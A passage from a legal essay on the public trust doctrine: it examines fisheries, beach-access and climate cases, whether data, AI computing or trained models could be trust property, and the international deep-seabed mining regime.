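The ruling is strong on its facts but a less certain guide to other cases. The plaintiffs called three experts on fisheries management. The state called none who could defend its system as a whole, and relied mostly on its own employees, whose opinions the judge often excluded. A better-prepared state might have shown that some of the decline came from dirty water, lost habitat or a changing climate. The judge also treated the 1997 statute's standard as the same, in all material respects, as the duties under the doctrine and the constitution.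 This gave him a definite standard to apply, but it is unclear what he would have done without the statute.

It is also unclear who the public was in this case. Commercial crews are members of the public too, as are the people who buy their fish. Anglers have an interest in smaller commercial catches, and an organised group with money for a six-year lawsuit may not speak for everyone else. Sax worried about well-organised groups capturing agencies, and citizen suits give such groups another way to get what they want. The usual safeguard is that the judge, not the plaintiff, decides what the trust requires.

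Collins decided only that the state was liable. He gave the parties 45 days to report on scheduling a second phase on remedies. The plaintiffs have asked for a declaration and orders about future management, but have not asked him to strike down any statute. A higher court could still reverse him, and Witek (2026) notes in *Court Finds North Carolina Fisheries Managers Violated the Public Trust* that the state appealed when it lost earlier motions.

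### A beach in Texas

Two months before the North Carolina ruling, the Texas Supreme Court threw out a suit over a public right that looks stronger on paper. The state had promised Texans free access to state-owned beaches on the Gulf of Mexico in a 1959 statute. In 2009, 77 per cent of voters approved a constitutional amendment on the subject (Langford and Lindell, 2026, *Texas Supreme Court blocks bid to stop SpaceX beach closures*). The amendment gives the public, "individually and collectively", an "unrestricted right" to use public beaches, described as a permanent easement. But under its last sentence, the section "does not create a private right of enforcement".

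Four years later SpaceX was choosing a launch site next to Boca Chica Beach, near the Mexican border. Federal regulators would approve the site only if the company could keep people away during launches, so the legislature let the county close the beach on launch days. An environmental group, SaveRGV, sued in 2021, and the Sierra Club and the Carrizo/Comecrudo Nation of Texas joined the suit. A trial judge dismissed the case, and an appeals court revived it in 2024.

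In *Texas General Land Office v. SaveRGV* (June 2026), Justice Huddle wrote for a unanimous court that the dismissal was correct. She reasoned that a private right belongs to a person, while a public right belongs to all citizens and officials usually exercise it. The 1959 statute had already given enforcement almost entirely to officials, and the amendment did not change that. She found one newspaper editorial from 2009 that had warned voters about this. Because the plaintiffs had no valid claim under the amendment, the government kept its immunity.

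The plaintiffs had replied that the amendment is part of the Texas Bill of Rights, which declares contrary laws void, and that they wanted only a declaration, not damages or an injunction. Huddle accepted that citizens can generally ask a court to declare such laws void. But no other clause in the Texas constitution contains a sentence like the amendment's last one, and the plaintiffs' reading would have left that sentence with very little effect. Her opinion is persuasive as an interpretation of the text.

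The result is still awkward for the public, because the officials with the power to enforce beach access were all on the other side of the case. The statute requires the state's land commissioner to "strictly and vigorously enforce" access, and it lets county attorneys and the attorney general sue. But the commissioner and the county were defendants, and the attorney general had joined the suit to defend the closures.

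Huddle did not decide whether the closures were lawful. At the March hearing, a justice asked whether closing the beach 365 days a year would go too far, and a lawyer defending the law said it probably would, The Texas Tribune reported. But because the ruling depended on who was suing, a private group could not use the amendment to challenge even a year-round closure. Huddle left room for suits on other grounds, such as the tribe's complaint that the closures interfere with its religious practices.

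The Texas case concerned a constitutional easement, and the court did not rely on the public trust doctrine by name, so the case does not settle how Texas judges would treat a claim under the doctrine. But comparing it with the North Carolina case shows that the wording of a right may matter much less than the wording about enforcement. The Texas amendment calls its right unrestricted, while North Carolina's constitution lets the legislature regulate fishing. Yet the North Carolina anglers won, because the appeal court let them sue the trustee and nothing in their constitution barred the suit.

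### Does the claim expire?

Delay usually helps whoever already holds the disputed property. If someone fences in a strip of a neighbour's garden and openly uses it for long enough, he can become its owner. A person who waits too long to sue may also lose the right to do so, an issue in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI.

Long private possession and a state's delay in asserting its rights generally do not defeat its claim to trust land. American courts adapted this rule from the English maxim that time does not run against the king. In *Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Mississippi* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the state's claim to 42 acres under a bayou and some small streams. The private claimants traced their title to Spanish grants from before Mississippi became a state and had long paid taxes on the land, but under Mississippi law neither their possession nor the state's delay could defeat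 the state's title.

The doctrine gives a further reason for this. If a legislature cannot give away a harbour by statute, it would be strange if an official could give it away by ignoring a fence for twenty years. The public also has no practical way to watch every mile of shoreline.

Enforcing the public's right after a long delay can harm landowners who have done nothing wrong. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in *Phillips*, objected that the decision would upset the settled expectations of landowners who had relied on their titles. Courts often soften the rule for that reason, as California's did when it let owners keep the bay lots they had already filled. Citizens challenging a recent permit may also face short deadlines under the statute that governs it, so delay may bar a lawsuit even though the public's underlying right survives.

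### What a court can order

Cancelling a transfer is the simplest remedy. When the Illinois court held the U.S. Steel grant void, the state kept the lakebed and nobody had to supervise anything afterwards. An injunction against building, like the one that stopped Loyola's campus extension, is nearly as simple. Courts can also order officials to reconsider a decision, as California's did over Mono Lake. That suit began in 1979, almost forty years after Los Angeles received its permits, and another eleven years passed between the court's decision and the order that cut the city's water diversions.

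Neglect is much harder for a judge to put right than a sale, because there is no deed to cancel. Collins found that North Carolina had 58 marine patrol officers for 2.5 million acres of water. If he ordered the state to enforce its fishing laws properly, it would need more officers, and the legislature controls the money. He could order officials to collect better data or write plans to rebuild particular stocks, but he would then have to check for years whether they had done it well.

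### A duty with no outside enforcer

Even if only the state can go to court to challenge an invalid gift of its harbour, the limit on such gifts still has some effect. If the grant is void, a cautious bank may refuse to lend against the land. The public's right also lasts, although its enforcement depends on who is elected. A later attorney general may sue to recover the land, and long delay will usually be no defence. A future Texas land commissioner could likewise decide to challenge the closures at Boca Chica.

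If the grant is only revocable, the public has even less, because the new owner has good title until officials choose to act. If officials keep the harbour but manage it badly, there may be nothing left to recover by the time someone better takes office. This risk is greater for a fish stock than for a lakebed, which can still be recovered decades later.

A private board might similarly lack the power to give away its mission and yet answer to no outsider. It could sign a contract handing over control and never challenge the contract. It could also keep control but neglect the mission, leaving no transfer for a court to cancel. The rule would protect the public only if a later board objected, or if an outsider, such as an attorney general with authority over charities, had the power and a reason to sue.

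## Does the doctrine reach beyond land and water?

The trust property in the cases so far was physical, such as a lakebed, a stream or a stock of herring. An organisation's mission is not a physical thing, so whether the doctrine could cover one depends partly on what can count as trust property.

Ordinary trust law allows many kinds of property to be held in trust. Daniel could hold Mina's money as cash, as shares or as the copyright in a novel. He could also hold a school's written promise to teach her for five years, because he could enforce that promise in court. But a trust needs some property, and Ruth's hope of inheriting money next year is not property she can put in trust today. Her instruction to spend the money on schooling is a term of the trust rather than trust property, and a mission looks more like that instruction than like the money.

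Judges have usually expanded the public trust to resources connected to waters it already covered. Ryan describes a dispute over the Scott River in California, where farmers pump groundwater that would otherwise feed the river. In 2018 a state appeals court held that the trust protects such groundwater because it is connected to a navigable river. Ryan still thinks the doctrine is most firmly established for water. Applying it to the air, radio frequencies or personal data would require judges to extend it much further.

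### The atmosphere

Over the past fifteen years, young people across the United States have sued to make governments cut greenhouse gas emissions. Varvastian's *A Natural Resource Beyond the Sky* describes their campaign to have judges recognise the atmosphere as a natural resource that governments must protect. The plaintiffs' argument is appealing because everyone depends on the air and Justinian's list of common things begins with it.

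The best-known case, *Juliana v. United States*, began in 2015. Twenty-one young people, an environmental group, and the climate scientist James Hansen, who acted for future generations, sued the federal government. They asked the court to order a national plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and remove excess carbon dioxide from the air.

District Judge Ann Aiken let the suit go ahead in 2016. She held that the trust binds the federal government as well as the states, and that Congress cannot legislate it away. But she did not decide whether the atmosphere is trust property. The plaintiffs had also complained about warmer and more acidic seas, and the federal government owns the seabed between three and twelve miles from the coast, so she thought they had a claim about trust property of the usual kind. She recognised that the suit also differed from the older cases because the plaintiffs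 accused the government of letting others ruin property it still nominally controlled, rather than of selling it.

In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit ended that stage of the case by two votes to one. The majority accepted that climate change was already harming some of the plaintiffs. One said water shortages had forced her from her home, and another had repeatedly fled floods. The majority also accepted that federal policies might be a substantial cause of the harm. But a plaintiff in federal court must show that a judge can do something about the harm, and the majority thought a plan to remake the country's energy supply involved too many policy choices for a judge to make or supervise. They "reluctantly" told the plaintiffs to take their case to elected officials and the voters. Judge Josephine Staton dissented, writing that the Constitution "does not condone the Nation's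 willful destruction".

The plaintiffs amended their complaint, and the appeals court again ordered the trial judge to dismiss it. On 24 March 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Justice Department, 2025). After nearly ten years, no appeals court in the case had decided whether the atmosphere is trust property. In October 2025, a federal judge in Montana dismissed *Lighthiser v. Trump*, a narrower suit against three of the president's energy orders. He too thought the remedy was beyond a court's power.

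Oregon's judges did answer the question. Olivia Chernaik and Kelsey Juliana, for whom the federal case was later named, sued the state with their guardians in 2011. They wanted an annual account of Oregon's carbon dioxide emissions and a plan for the state to do its part in returning the atmosphere to 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2100. The state agreed that climate change was a very serious problem and would probably do some damage to Oregon's fisheries, beaches and water supplies.

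In *Chernaik v. Brown* (2020), a majority of the Oregon Supreme Court held that the trust covers navigable waters and the land under them. The judges said that it could grow to include other natural resources, but they declined to extend it "at this time". They also rejected the plaintiffs' test for extending it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Oregon Supreme Court Rejects Expansion of Public Trust Doctrine in Climate Change* (2020) describes that test as covering any resource that is hard to hold or improve and has great value to the public for uses such as commerce. The test is loose enough that wind would seem to pass, and perhaps scenery too if tourism counts as commerce.

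The plaintiffs also lost on the rivers, which everyone agreed were trust property. They argued that Oregon owed them the care a private trustee would owe, including protection from substantial harm. They relied on a 2015 decision in which the same court had compared the state's duties towards wildlife to a trustee's, while calling the trust an imperfect metaphor. The majority refused to impose a private trustee's duties on the state, and Chief Justice Martha Walters dissented. So in Oregon, proving that something is trust property does not by itself oblige the state to protect it from climate change. The North Carolina judge who ruled on coastal fisheries in 2026 expected much more of a trustee, but he had a statute and two constitutional clauses to rely on.

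Blumm and Schauer (2024), in *Establishing a Legal Guardian to Protect the Public's Rights*, see *Chernaik* as part of a longer retreat. In 2005 the Oregon attorney general's office issued an opinion limiting the trust to waters whose beds the state had acquired at statehood. The state then denied the trust's protection to a 400-acre navigable lake and to the atmosphere.

Judges have good reason to hesitate over the air in particular, because a trustee needs some control over the trust property. Illinois could keep a railroad off its lakebed, but Oregon has no way to keep out carbon dioxide emitted elsewhere. No Oregon official, however faithful, could bring the atmosphere's carbon dioxide to 350 parts per million, though that does not excuse the state from limiting its own emissions.

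### Rights written into constitutions

Young plaintiffs have done better where a state constitution protects the environment. In *Held v. Montana*, the Montana Supreme Court (2024) ruled that the state's constitutional right to a "clean and healthful environment" includes a stable climate system. The legislature had restricted what state agencies could consider about greenhouse gases when reviewing a project's environmental effects. Jones Day's *Montana Supreme Court Holds State Constitution Includes Protections Against Climate Change* (2025) reports that the court held six to one that these restrictions violated the right.

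The remedy was also much simpler than the one sought in *Juliana*. The Montana judges could strike down a rule that kept agencies from considering relevant information, without having to write an energy plan or supervise one for decades. A federal court might also have found such a request easier to grant.

*Held* is not strictly a public trust ruling, because the constitutional clauses behind it declare a right and a duty but do not mention a trust. Hawaii's constitution does declare that the state holds all public natural resources in trust for the people. In 2024 Hawaii settled a youth suit, *Navahine*, by agreeing to plan for a transport system with no net emissions by 2045. The settlement does not bind other courts, though Jones Day calls it a landmark.

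Pennsylvania offers the clearest example of a new kind of trust property. In 1971 its voters approved an Environmental Rights Amendment, which makes the state trustee of Pennsylvania's "public natural resources" for all the people, "including generations yet to come". Decades later the state leased forest land to companies drilling for natural gas. The Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation sued after legislators moved much of the income from a conservation fund into the general budget.

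In *PEDF v. Commonwealth* (2017), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that the amendment created a real trust and that the state owed the same duties of prudence, loyalty and impartiality as a private trustee. The gas belonged to the trust, so the royalties companies paid for it did too, and the state had to spend them on conserving public natural resources. In 2021 the court applied the same rule to rents and to the bonuses companies paid for signing leases.

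Pennsylvania's judges let the state sell gas but treated the proceeds as trust property, as a court would treat the cash if Daniel sold Mina's bonds and kept the money. The state could exchange one form of trust property for another as long as the new form served the old purpose. This is a different kind of protection from Field's. Chicago had only one harbour, and no payment from the railroad could have given the public another.

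Some of those judges have denied that the text made the difference. In a 2013 case, *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth*, three justices wrote that certain rights are "secured rather than bestowed by the Constitution", which Blumm and Schaffer quote to support their view that the trust limits every government. If the justices are right, Pennsylvanians would have had much the same rights without the amendment. But Oregon's judges, who had no comparable clause, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a trustee's duties. Voters can give courts permission to borrow from trust law by putting the word "trustee" in a constitution.

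### Radio frequencies and old books

Judges have also had to decide whether the trust can cover intangible things. In the 1990s India's Supreme Court adopted the public trust doctrine as part of the country's constitutional law, and Ryan notes that the court drew on California's Mono Lake decision. It later applied the idea to the radio frequencies that mobile phone companies use.

In 2008 the telecoms minister, A. Raja, issued 122 licences that came with access to these frequencies and charged a price set in 2001. Licences were supposed to go to whoever applied first, but he gave priority to the companies that first met the conditions in their offer letters, so some overtook others that had applied before them. After companies had applied, he also moved the cut-off date to an earlier day, which excluded many of them. In February 2012 the court cancelled all 122 licences. The judges treated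 the frequencies as a scarce natural resource that the state held for the people, and wanted the government to auction them. They relied on the constitutional guarantee of equality as well as the trust. Later that year, a larger panel of the court advised that the constitution does not require an auction for every natural resource.

Radio frequencies work well as trust property because a government can specify which ones a company may use and where, and can reassign them if the company loses its licence. The Indian judges objected to a bad sale but did not ban all sales, so their approach is closer to Nevada's requirement of a fair price than to Field's worry about control.

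A court in Washington was much less receptive in a dispute over old books. Eric Eldred ran a free website that published works whose copyright had expired. He was preparing to add works from 1923, such as Robert Frost's *New Hampshire*, whose copyrights were due to expire at the end of 1998. That October, Congress extended existing copyrights by twenty years.

Eldred's lawyers argued in the *Eldred v. Reno* complaint that a government may not transfer common property into private hands without some public benefit in exchange. They admitted that courts had traditionally applied this rule to land but thought it should also cover intangible property. In a separate claim, they argued that extending a copyright cannot encourage anyone to write a book that already exists.

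In *Eldred v. Reno* (1999), Judge June Green of the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the trust argument in a few lines. She wrote that the doctrine applies to navigable waters and not copyrights, but gave no reason. By the time the case reached the US Supreme Court as *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the challenge rested on the Constitution's copyright clause and the right to free speech, and Eldred lost seven to two.

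A better reason for Green to give would have been that the public did not yet have the right to copy Frost's book when Congress acted. People only expected to get that right within a few months, and an expectation usually cannot be held in trust. The extension also had an end date, and Frost's book became free to copy in 2019, which makes the extension look like one of the "exclusive and temporary enjoyments" that Kirkpatrick thought a legislature could grant.

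Eldred's lawyers partly answered this by listing eleven laws since 1962 that had lengthened existing copyrights. Each law set a limit, but if Congress keeps extending the term, the copyrights may never expire, much as a tenant with endless renewals may never have to return the land. Kearney and Merrill note that Richard Epstein also suggested applying the doctrine to the 1998 extension. That fits his view of the trust as a rule against giving away public assets for nothing, since copyright owners paid nothing for the extra twenty years.

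### Personal data and computing power

In *The Public Trust in Data* (2021), the law professor Aziz Huq argues that states and cities should create public trusts for their residents' personal data, including records of where they go. As trustee, the state or city could let companies use the data, and even transfer limited rights in it, but only if this benefited the broad public and not just a handful of firms. Courts would enforce those limits.

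Huq wants legislators to create these trusts, which avoids the awkward claim that personal data has always been public property. But private companies already hold a great deal of it, so a state would have to gain control of the data before it could promise to keep control. Records of people's movements also tempt governments to misuse them in ways a lakebed does not. Cancelling a bad transfer would be harder too, because a judge can restore a lakebed to the state, but a company may still have a copy of a database after the judge has ruled.

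Anyone who wants to hold AI resources in public trust has to say who the trustee would be and what it would hold. Computing power is the easiest case, because it comes from machines with an identifiable owner. In 2025 California passed a law, SB 53, that set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI. But public ownership does not create a trust, and a legislature can ordinarily sell public computers. It would probably want to sell them after a few years, because chips go out of date, so a duty to keep those particular machines would make little sense. A duty to keep providing the public with computing power would be more useful, but the public would then be relying on a promise of service more than on a trust over a thing.

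Training data, the text and images from which AI systems learn, is harder to place in trust. A state could hold its own archives in trust, but not novels and photographs that other people own. A trained AI system is at least a definite set of files. A state that owned one could let many people use it without giving up its own copy. The terms of the trust would have to specify who may run the system, change it or release it. If a private company owned the system, the state would first have to acquire it, or the company would have to put it in trust voluntarily.

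### Is submerged land a special case?

The argument for extending the doctrine is that a harbour mattered mainly because people depended on it and a company with influence over legislators could take it from them, rather than because it was a body of water. The website for *Eldred v. Reno* reproduces a passage that sets out three similar principles: some things are so important to everyone that private ownership would be unwise, these things come more from nature than from anyone's enterprise, and a government's job is to serve the general public.

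Public dependence cannot be enough by itself to bring property under the doctrine. People depend on bread and medicine, and most countries leave both largely to private producers. Chicago's harbour was different because shippers could not easily have gone to a competitor. The risk of capture is also too common to identify a special class of property. An industry can lobby for a tax break as easily as for a lakebed, and courts don't normally cancel tax breaks because the lobbying succeeded. Limiting the doctrine to things found in nature would narrow it, but would exclude Eldred's books and most AI systems, because people made them.

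Kearney and Merrill warn that submerged land may be a "uniquely vexed resource", meaning that its ownership was unusually uncertain. In Chicago, the railroad, the city, the state and the federal government each had a plausible legal claim to control the lakebed. The ban on transfers grew out of that dispute. Kearney and Merrill therefore advise caution in applying the ban to old forests, works of art or cyberspace.

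This explains how the ban arose better than it explains why courts have kept it. In 1892 the Supreme Court settled most of the uncertainty about who owned the Chicago lakebed, but judges were still using the doctrine to stop transfers there a century later. Uncertain ownership does make a ban easier to accept, though, because someone who buys land with a doubtful title has less reason to complain about losing it than someone who buys under settled law.

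Kearney and Merrill's stronger point is that ships need both open water and docks, and a dock is useful only if its owner can keep others from building on the same spot. If shore owners control the lakebed, they may build too many docks and leave too little open water. If the state has to keep the whole lakebed, there may be too few docks for the open water to be much use. Kearney and Merrill would prefer rules fitted to each body of water, perhaps with an agency to oversee them. That approach requires some confidence in public officials, whereas a judge who enforces a ban on transfers assumes they cannot be relied on.

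The same reasoning helps sort the newer claims. Radio frequencies often need exclusive users because strong signals on the same frequency can interfere, so a complete ban on private rights would waste them. Old books need no exclusive user, so they are a better candidate for a ban than Green's ruling would suggest. A ban on sale would achieve very little for the atmosphere, because no government is trying to sell it. The plaintiffs in *Juliana* and *Chernaik* needed a duty of care, which Field's opinion supports much less than it supports a limit on transfers.

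Courts and scholars have extended the trust to groundwater, wild birds, gas royalties and radio frequencies, and have proposed extending it to air and data. All of these are resources that someone can use, damage or hand over. None of these extensions treats a promise or a purpose as the trust property. The Pennsylvania court came fairly close, because it held the state to a purpose after the gas was gone, but that purpose was attached to money the court could trace.

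The older cases about governing power come closer still, because they concern something that is not a resource. In *Stone v. Mississippi*, the lottery case, the legislature could not sell its authority to protect public health and morals. But that authority was a power of government that the people had delegated to their legislators, and a company's board has no such power.

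## Can anything be held in trust for humanity as a whole?

Illinois held its harbour for its people, who could vote out legislators for giving it away. An organisation that names humanity as its beneficiary, as some AI laboratories do, has no such electorate to answer to. Humanity has no legislature or attorney general, and it cannot meet to appoint a trustee or release one. Yet states have agreed by treaty to hold the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, about half of the ocean floor, for everyone.

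### The common heritage of mankind

Lawyers call this part of the seabed "the Area". Potato-sized lumps of rock called nodules, which contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, lie across much of it. In a 1967 speech to the UN General Assembly, the Maltese diplomat Arvid Pardo argued that no nation should appropriate the deep seabed and that nobody should exploit it commercially without international rules. The Policy Center for the New South treats the speech as the turning point for the idea. In 1970 the General Assembly declared the Area the common heritage of mankind, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made that principle binding on the states that joined.

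The United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area* reproduces the two articles that contain the main rules. Article 136 reads in full: "The Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind." Under Article 137, no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and no state, company or person may appropriate any of it. All rights in the resources are "vested in mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act", and the resources "are not subject to alienation".

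The Authority is the International Seabed Authority, which meets in Kingston, Jamaica. Every state that joins the Convention becomes a member of the Authority, which now has more than 170 members. According to IISD's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), an account of the Authority's latest session, all members sit in an Assembly that sets general policy. A Council of 36 supervises the regime, and a commission of 41 experts reviews applications and monitors the companies.

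Together, the two articles are closer to an ordinary trust than most of what American courts have called one, although neither contains the word "trust". They identify the property, the beneficiary and the body that must act for it, and they put the ban on transfers in writing. Justice Field had to work all of that out in *Illinois Central*, and he left open whether a forbidden grant was void or only revocable. Article 137 settles this among the members, who must not recognise any appropriation of the Area. Between them, a forbidden claim has no legal effect from the start and does not need to be repealed.

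### A ban on sale that allows mining

The Authority can still license mining, because Article 137 distinguishes resources on the seabed from minerals that someone has recovered. A nodule on the seabed belongs to mankind, but a company that recovers it under the Authority's rules can own and sell it. The members must then share the financial benefits of mining equitably. This arrangement resembles the Pennsylvania ruling that let the state sell gas as long as it treated the royalties as trust property.

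The Convention is stricter than *Illinois Central* about the seabed itself, but it can be looser about the minerals. It has no equivalent of Field's two exceptions for the seabed, so no part of it can be sold, however small. A company can acquire minerals if it satisfies rules that the Authority writes, and these need not include Field's test of whether the loss would substantially impair what remains. The rules must protect marine life from harmful effects, but nodules grow by only a few millimetres in a million years. A company could strip a large tract of its nodules while mankind kept full title to the seabed.

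Field's main concern was control, and the Convention preserves more of it than the Lake Front Act did. The Authority has a mandate to "organize, regulate, and control" mining in the Area. A company needs a member state to sponsor it, and it receives a contract but no land. Exploration contracts run for 15 years, and the Council can extend them for five more.

The Convention's third annex also requires companies to share mining sites, whereas Illinois got nothing comparable from the railroad. A company that applies to explore a new nodule field must propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then chooses which half to reserve for developing countries or for its own planned mining arm, the Enterprise. Since the company does not know which half it will lose, it has good reason to divide the area fairly.

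The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has not yet licensed commercial mining because its members are still negotiating the rules. By July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause. Others complained about the delay, and several contractors have cut their spending on exploration.

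The Authority has not yet had to choose between earning income from mining and protecting the seabed. That choice may be awkward for a trustee that regulates mining, plans to mine through the Enterprise and is short of money. IISD reports that 49 members are at least two years behind on their contributions.

### Who can take the Authority to court

If the Authority fails in its duty, people cannot sue it as members of mankind. The Convention set up a special court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which hears cases brought by the Authority, its member states and companies it has contracts with.

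Contractors brought the first such cases. In July 2025 the Council asked for more information from contractors that might be breaking their obligations. The commission of experts later singled out two, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining. Both are subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that was also asking the United States for permission to mine. The two subsidiaries sued the Authority, arguing that it had not explained the inquiry well enough for them to answer its questions.

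On 18 July 2026 the Chamber ordered the Authority to follow due process and clarify its questions, but let the inquiry continue. PINA's *ITLOS issues landmark ruling backing Nauru, Tonga Seabed Mining contractors* (2026) describes these orders as the Chamber's first decisions in contested cases. The headline overstates the companies' success, since they had asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry and it did not.

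The orders also show a limit on the Chamber's power. As ITLOS explains in *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), Article 189 bars the judges from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion, but they could hear these cases because fair procedure is a separate matter. In *Before Exploitation Begins*, Hong (2026) welcomes this division because it leaves supervision with the Authority while preventing it from acting in secret.

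The division works less well for the beneficiary. Suppose the Authority licensed a mine too cheaply, or before anyone understood the damage it would do. A member state could sue, but the Chamber might well treat the price and the timing as matters of discretion. The Illinois judges who cancelled the sale to U.S. Steel examined the legislature's reasons and rejected them, and Article 189 seems designed to prevent the Chamber from doing the same.

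The Chamber has taken a broader view of who may claim compensation for damage caused by others. In a 2011 advisory opinion on states that sponsor mining companies, it said the Authority arguably had an implied right to claim on mankind's behalf, because Article 137 requires the Authority to act for mankind. It added that each member state might also be entitled to claim, since the duty to protect the Area's environment is owed to all of them. No one has yet tested either suggestion in a contested case.

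### Whether the members can give it up

In Article 311(6) of the Convention, the members agreed never to amend the basic principle of common heritage or join a treaty that departs from it. This goes further than Field's opinion, in which he did not say whether the people of Illinois could change the rule.

The members can still change many of the rules around the principle. Rich countries disliked the original mining rules, so in 1994 the members adopted a further agreement that dropped production limits and compulsory transfers of mining technology. The common heritage principle remained, but developing countries lost much of what they had expected from it. A member can also leave the Convention on a year's notice. And if every member agreed to replace the treaty, it is hard to see who could hold them to Article 311(6), since they would have released each other from that promise and mankind,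 though its beneficiary, is not a party to it.

### The United States goes its own way

The United States never joined the Convention. Its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine the seabed in international waters. The Act disclaims any American sovereignty over that seabed or ownership of it. The United States regards mining there as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, where a crew may keep its catch even though nobody owns the ocean.

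This is close to the reading of Roman law in which "common to all" meant open to the first taker. The Convention's members are closer to Chief Justice Kirkpatrick, who thought that what is common to everyone must stay common. So both sides can agree that no country owns the deep seabed but still disagree about whether a company may take its resources.

The Act was little used for decades. In March 2025 the American subsidiary of The Metals Company announced that it would apply under the Act, and on 24 April President Trump signed an executive order to speed up licences and permits. A second firm, Deep Sea Minerals, announced in June 2026 that NOAA had found its application in "substantial compliance" (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). By October the areas companies were claiming under American law were similar in size to those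 licensed by the Authority, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026).

NOAA has accepted applications as complete but had approved none by July 2026, as the American delegation stressed in Kingston. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company announced on 9 November that it expected a decision on its exploration licence and commercial permit by mid-December. NOAA had still not announced a decision at the start of December.

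The United States awarded two seabed leases off American Samoa on 19 November 2026, but Article 137 does not apply to them. They lie within American jurisdiction, according to *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026), by the campaign group Seas At Risk. The leases allow mapping and surveys but not yet mining. Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026) reports that the winning company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, which is about 19 cents an acre. Anyone challenging that price as a breach of public trust would first have to persuade a judge that the doctrine binds the federal government. Blumm and Schaffer argue that it does, but the courts in Washington have rejected that view.

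### Objections in Kingston and a lawsuit in Hawaii

When The Metals Company announced its plan, the Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, warned that any unilateral mining "would constitute a violation of international law". At the July 2026 session many members agreed that only the Authority could control mining in the Area. Several also objected that the American applications covered about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved areas, the halves that the Authority had set aside for the Enterprise and developing countries.

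The members were much less united about what to do. Carvalho proposed that the Assembly ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion. One question in her draft was whether the ban on appropriating the seabed had become customary law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty. Another was how far members must refuse to recognise claims to the Area and to minerals taken from it. Russia supported the request, and China supported it in principle. But Tonga thought it might be too soon, Singapore complained that the draft had arrived late, and Antigua and Barbuda feared that too narrow an answer could weaken the Authority. The Assembly postponed the matter until its next session, in July 2027.

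The Council also had some power over The Metals Company, because the Nauru subsidiary's exploration contract was about to expire. Greenpeace argued that data collected under the Authority's contracts had gone into the American application, and it wanted the Council to use its decision on the contract to respond to unilateral mining. On 20 July, two days after the Chamber's order, the Council extended the contract for five years. France, Germany and others insisted that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry, and they had a fair legal reason to keep the two separate, since nobody had yet found a breach. But The Metals Company remains in the Authority's system while seeking a permit to mine outside it.

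The most direct legal challenge came in an American court under American law. On 30 September the Conservation Council for Hawaiʻi and the Center for Biological Diversity sued NOAA for certifying The Metals Company's exploration application. According to the Center's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), the groups allege that the agency withheld the studies and company information the public needed to comment. If they win, NOAA may have to publish the documents and start again, but it could still issue the licence.

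### States as trustees

The seabed regime rests on a treaty, so it is hard to apply to a country that did not sign. Several legal scholars have looked for a duty to humanity that does not depend on a signature.

Edith Brown Weiss, an American international lawyer, proposed a planetary trust in a 1984 article and developed it in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). Each generation holds the earth in trust for later ones but may also use it. It must pass on a comparable range of options, an environment in no worse condition, and fair access to both. A generation could presumably use up a metal if it left a good substitute. The unborn cannot sue, so she wanted a guardian or representative to act for future generations as a group, much as the climate scientist James Hansen tried to do in *Juliana*. The living cannot release themselves from the duty, because the people who would have to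 consent do not exist yet. The trust would be hard to enforce, because the trustee is everyone alive and a guardian needs a particular defendant to sue.

Eyal Benvenisti's *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013) identifies a more definite trustee, the state. He compares modern states to owners of small flats in a crowded tower block, whose actions affect neighbours who have no say in them. Each state therefore owes something to outsiders as well as to its citizens. Under this modest duty, officials should listen to the foreigners a decision affects, take their interests into account, and accommodate them when doing so places little or no burden on their own people. Benvenisti relies more on states hearing foreigners and giving reasons than on courts that could overrule a state's decision. The duty comes with power over territory, so a state cannot renounce the duty and keep the power.

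By that standard, the American procedure looks better on paper than the reaction in Kingston suggests. The US delegation pointed to a 60-day comment period and a public hearing, and welcomed views from abroad. But if the Hawaii lawsuit's claim about the missing studies is correct, people were invited to comment on documents they could not read. NOAA could also hear everyone, give careful reasons and still grant the licence, because Benvenisti's duty requires it to consider outsiders' views but not to decide in their favour.

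Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent go further in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). They argue that each state is a fiduciary for its own people, meaning that it holds power over their interests and must use that power for them. In their view, a state has authority to make law only because it holds power on behalf of the people subject to it, so a government that enslaves its people is not exercising sovereignty. States together also have duties to humanity. Individuals can complain to a human rights court if their state has accepted the court's jurisdiction, and other states can object to breaches of duties owed to all.

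Criddle and Fox-Decent use this account to explain peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the bans on slavery and genocide, that no treaty can set aside. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that conflicts with such a rule is void. States therefore lack the power to make one, which is the kind of limit Locke's argument implied for legislators. But the reasoning works best for things a state may never do to a person. It applies much less clearly to a state that lets a company collect nodules from the sea floor, because that state may still be acting as a sovereign. Few lawyers list the common heritage principle among the peremptory norms.

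### Borrowing from the public trust doctrine

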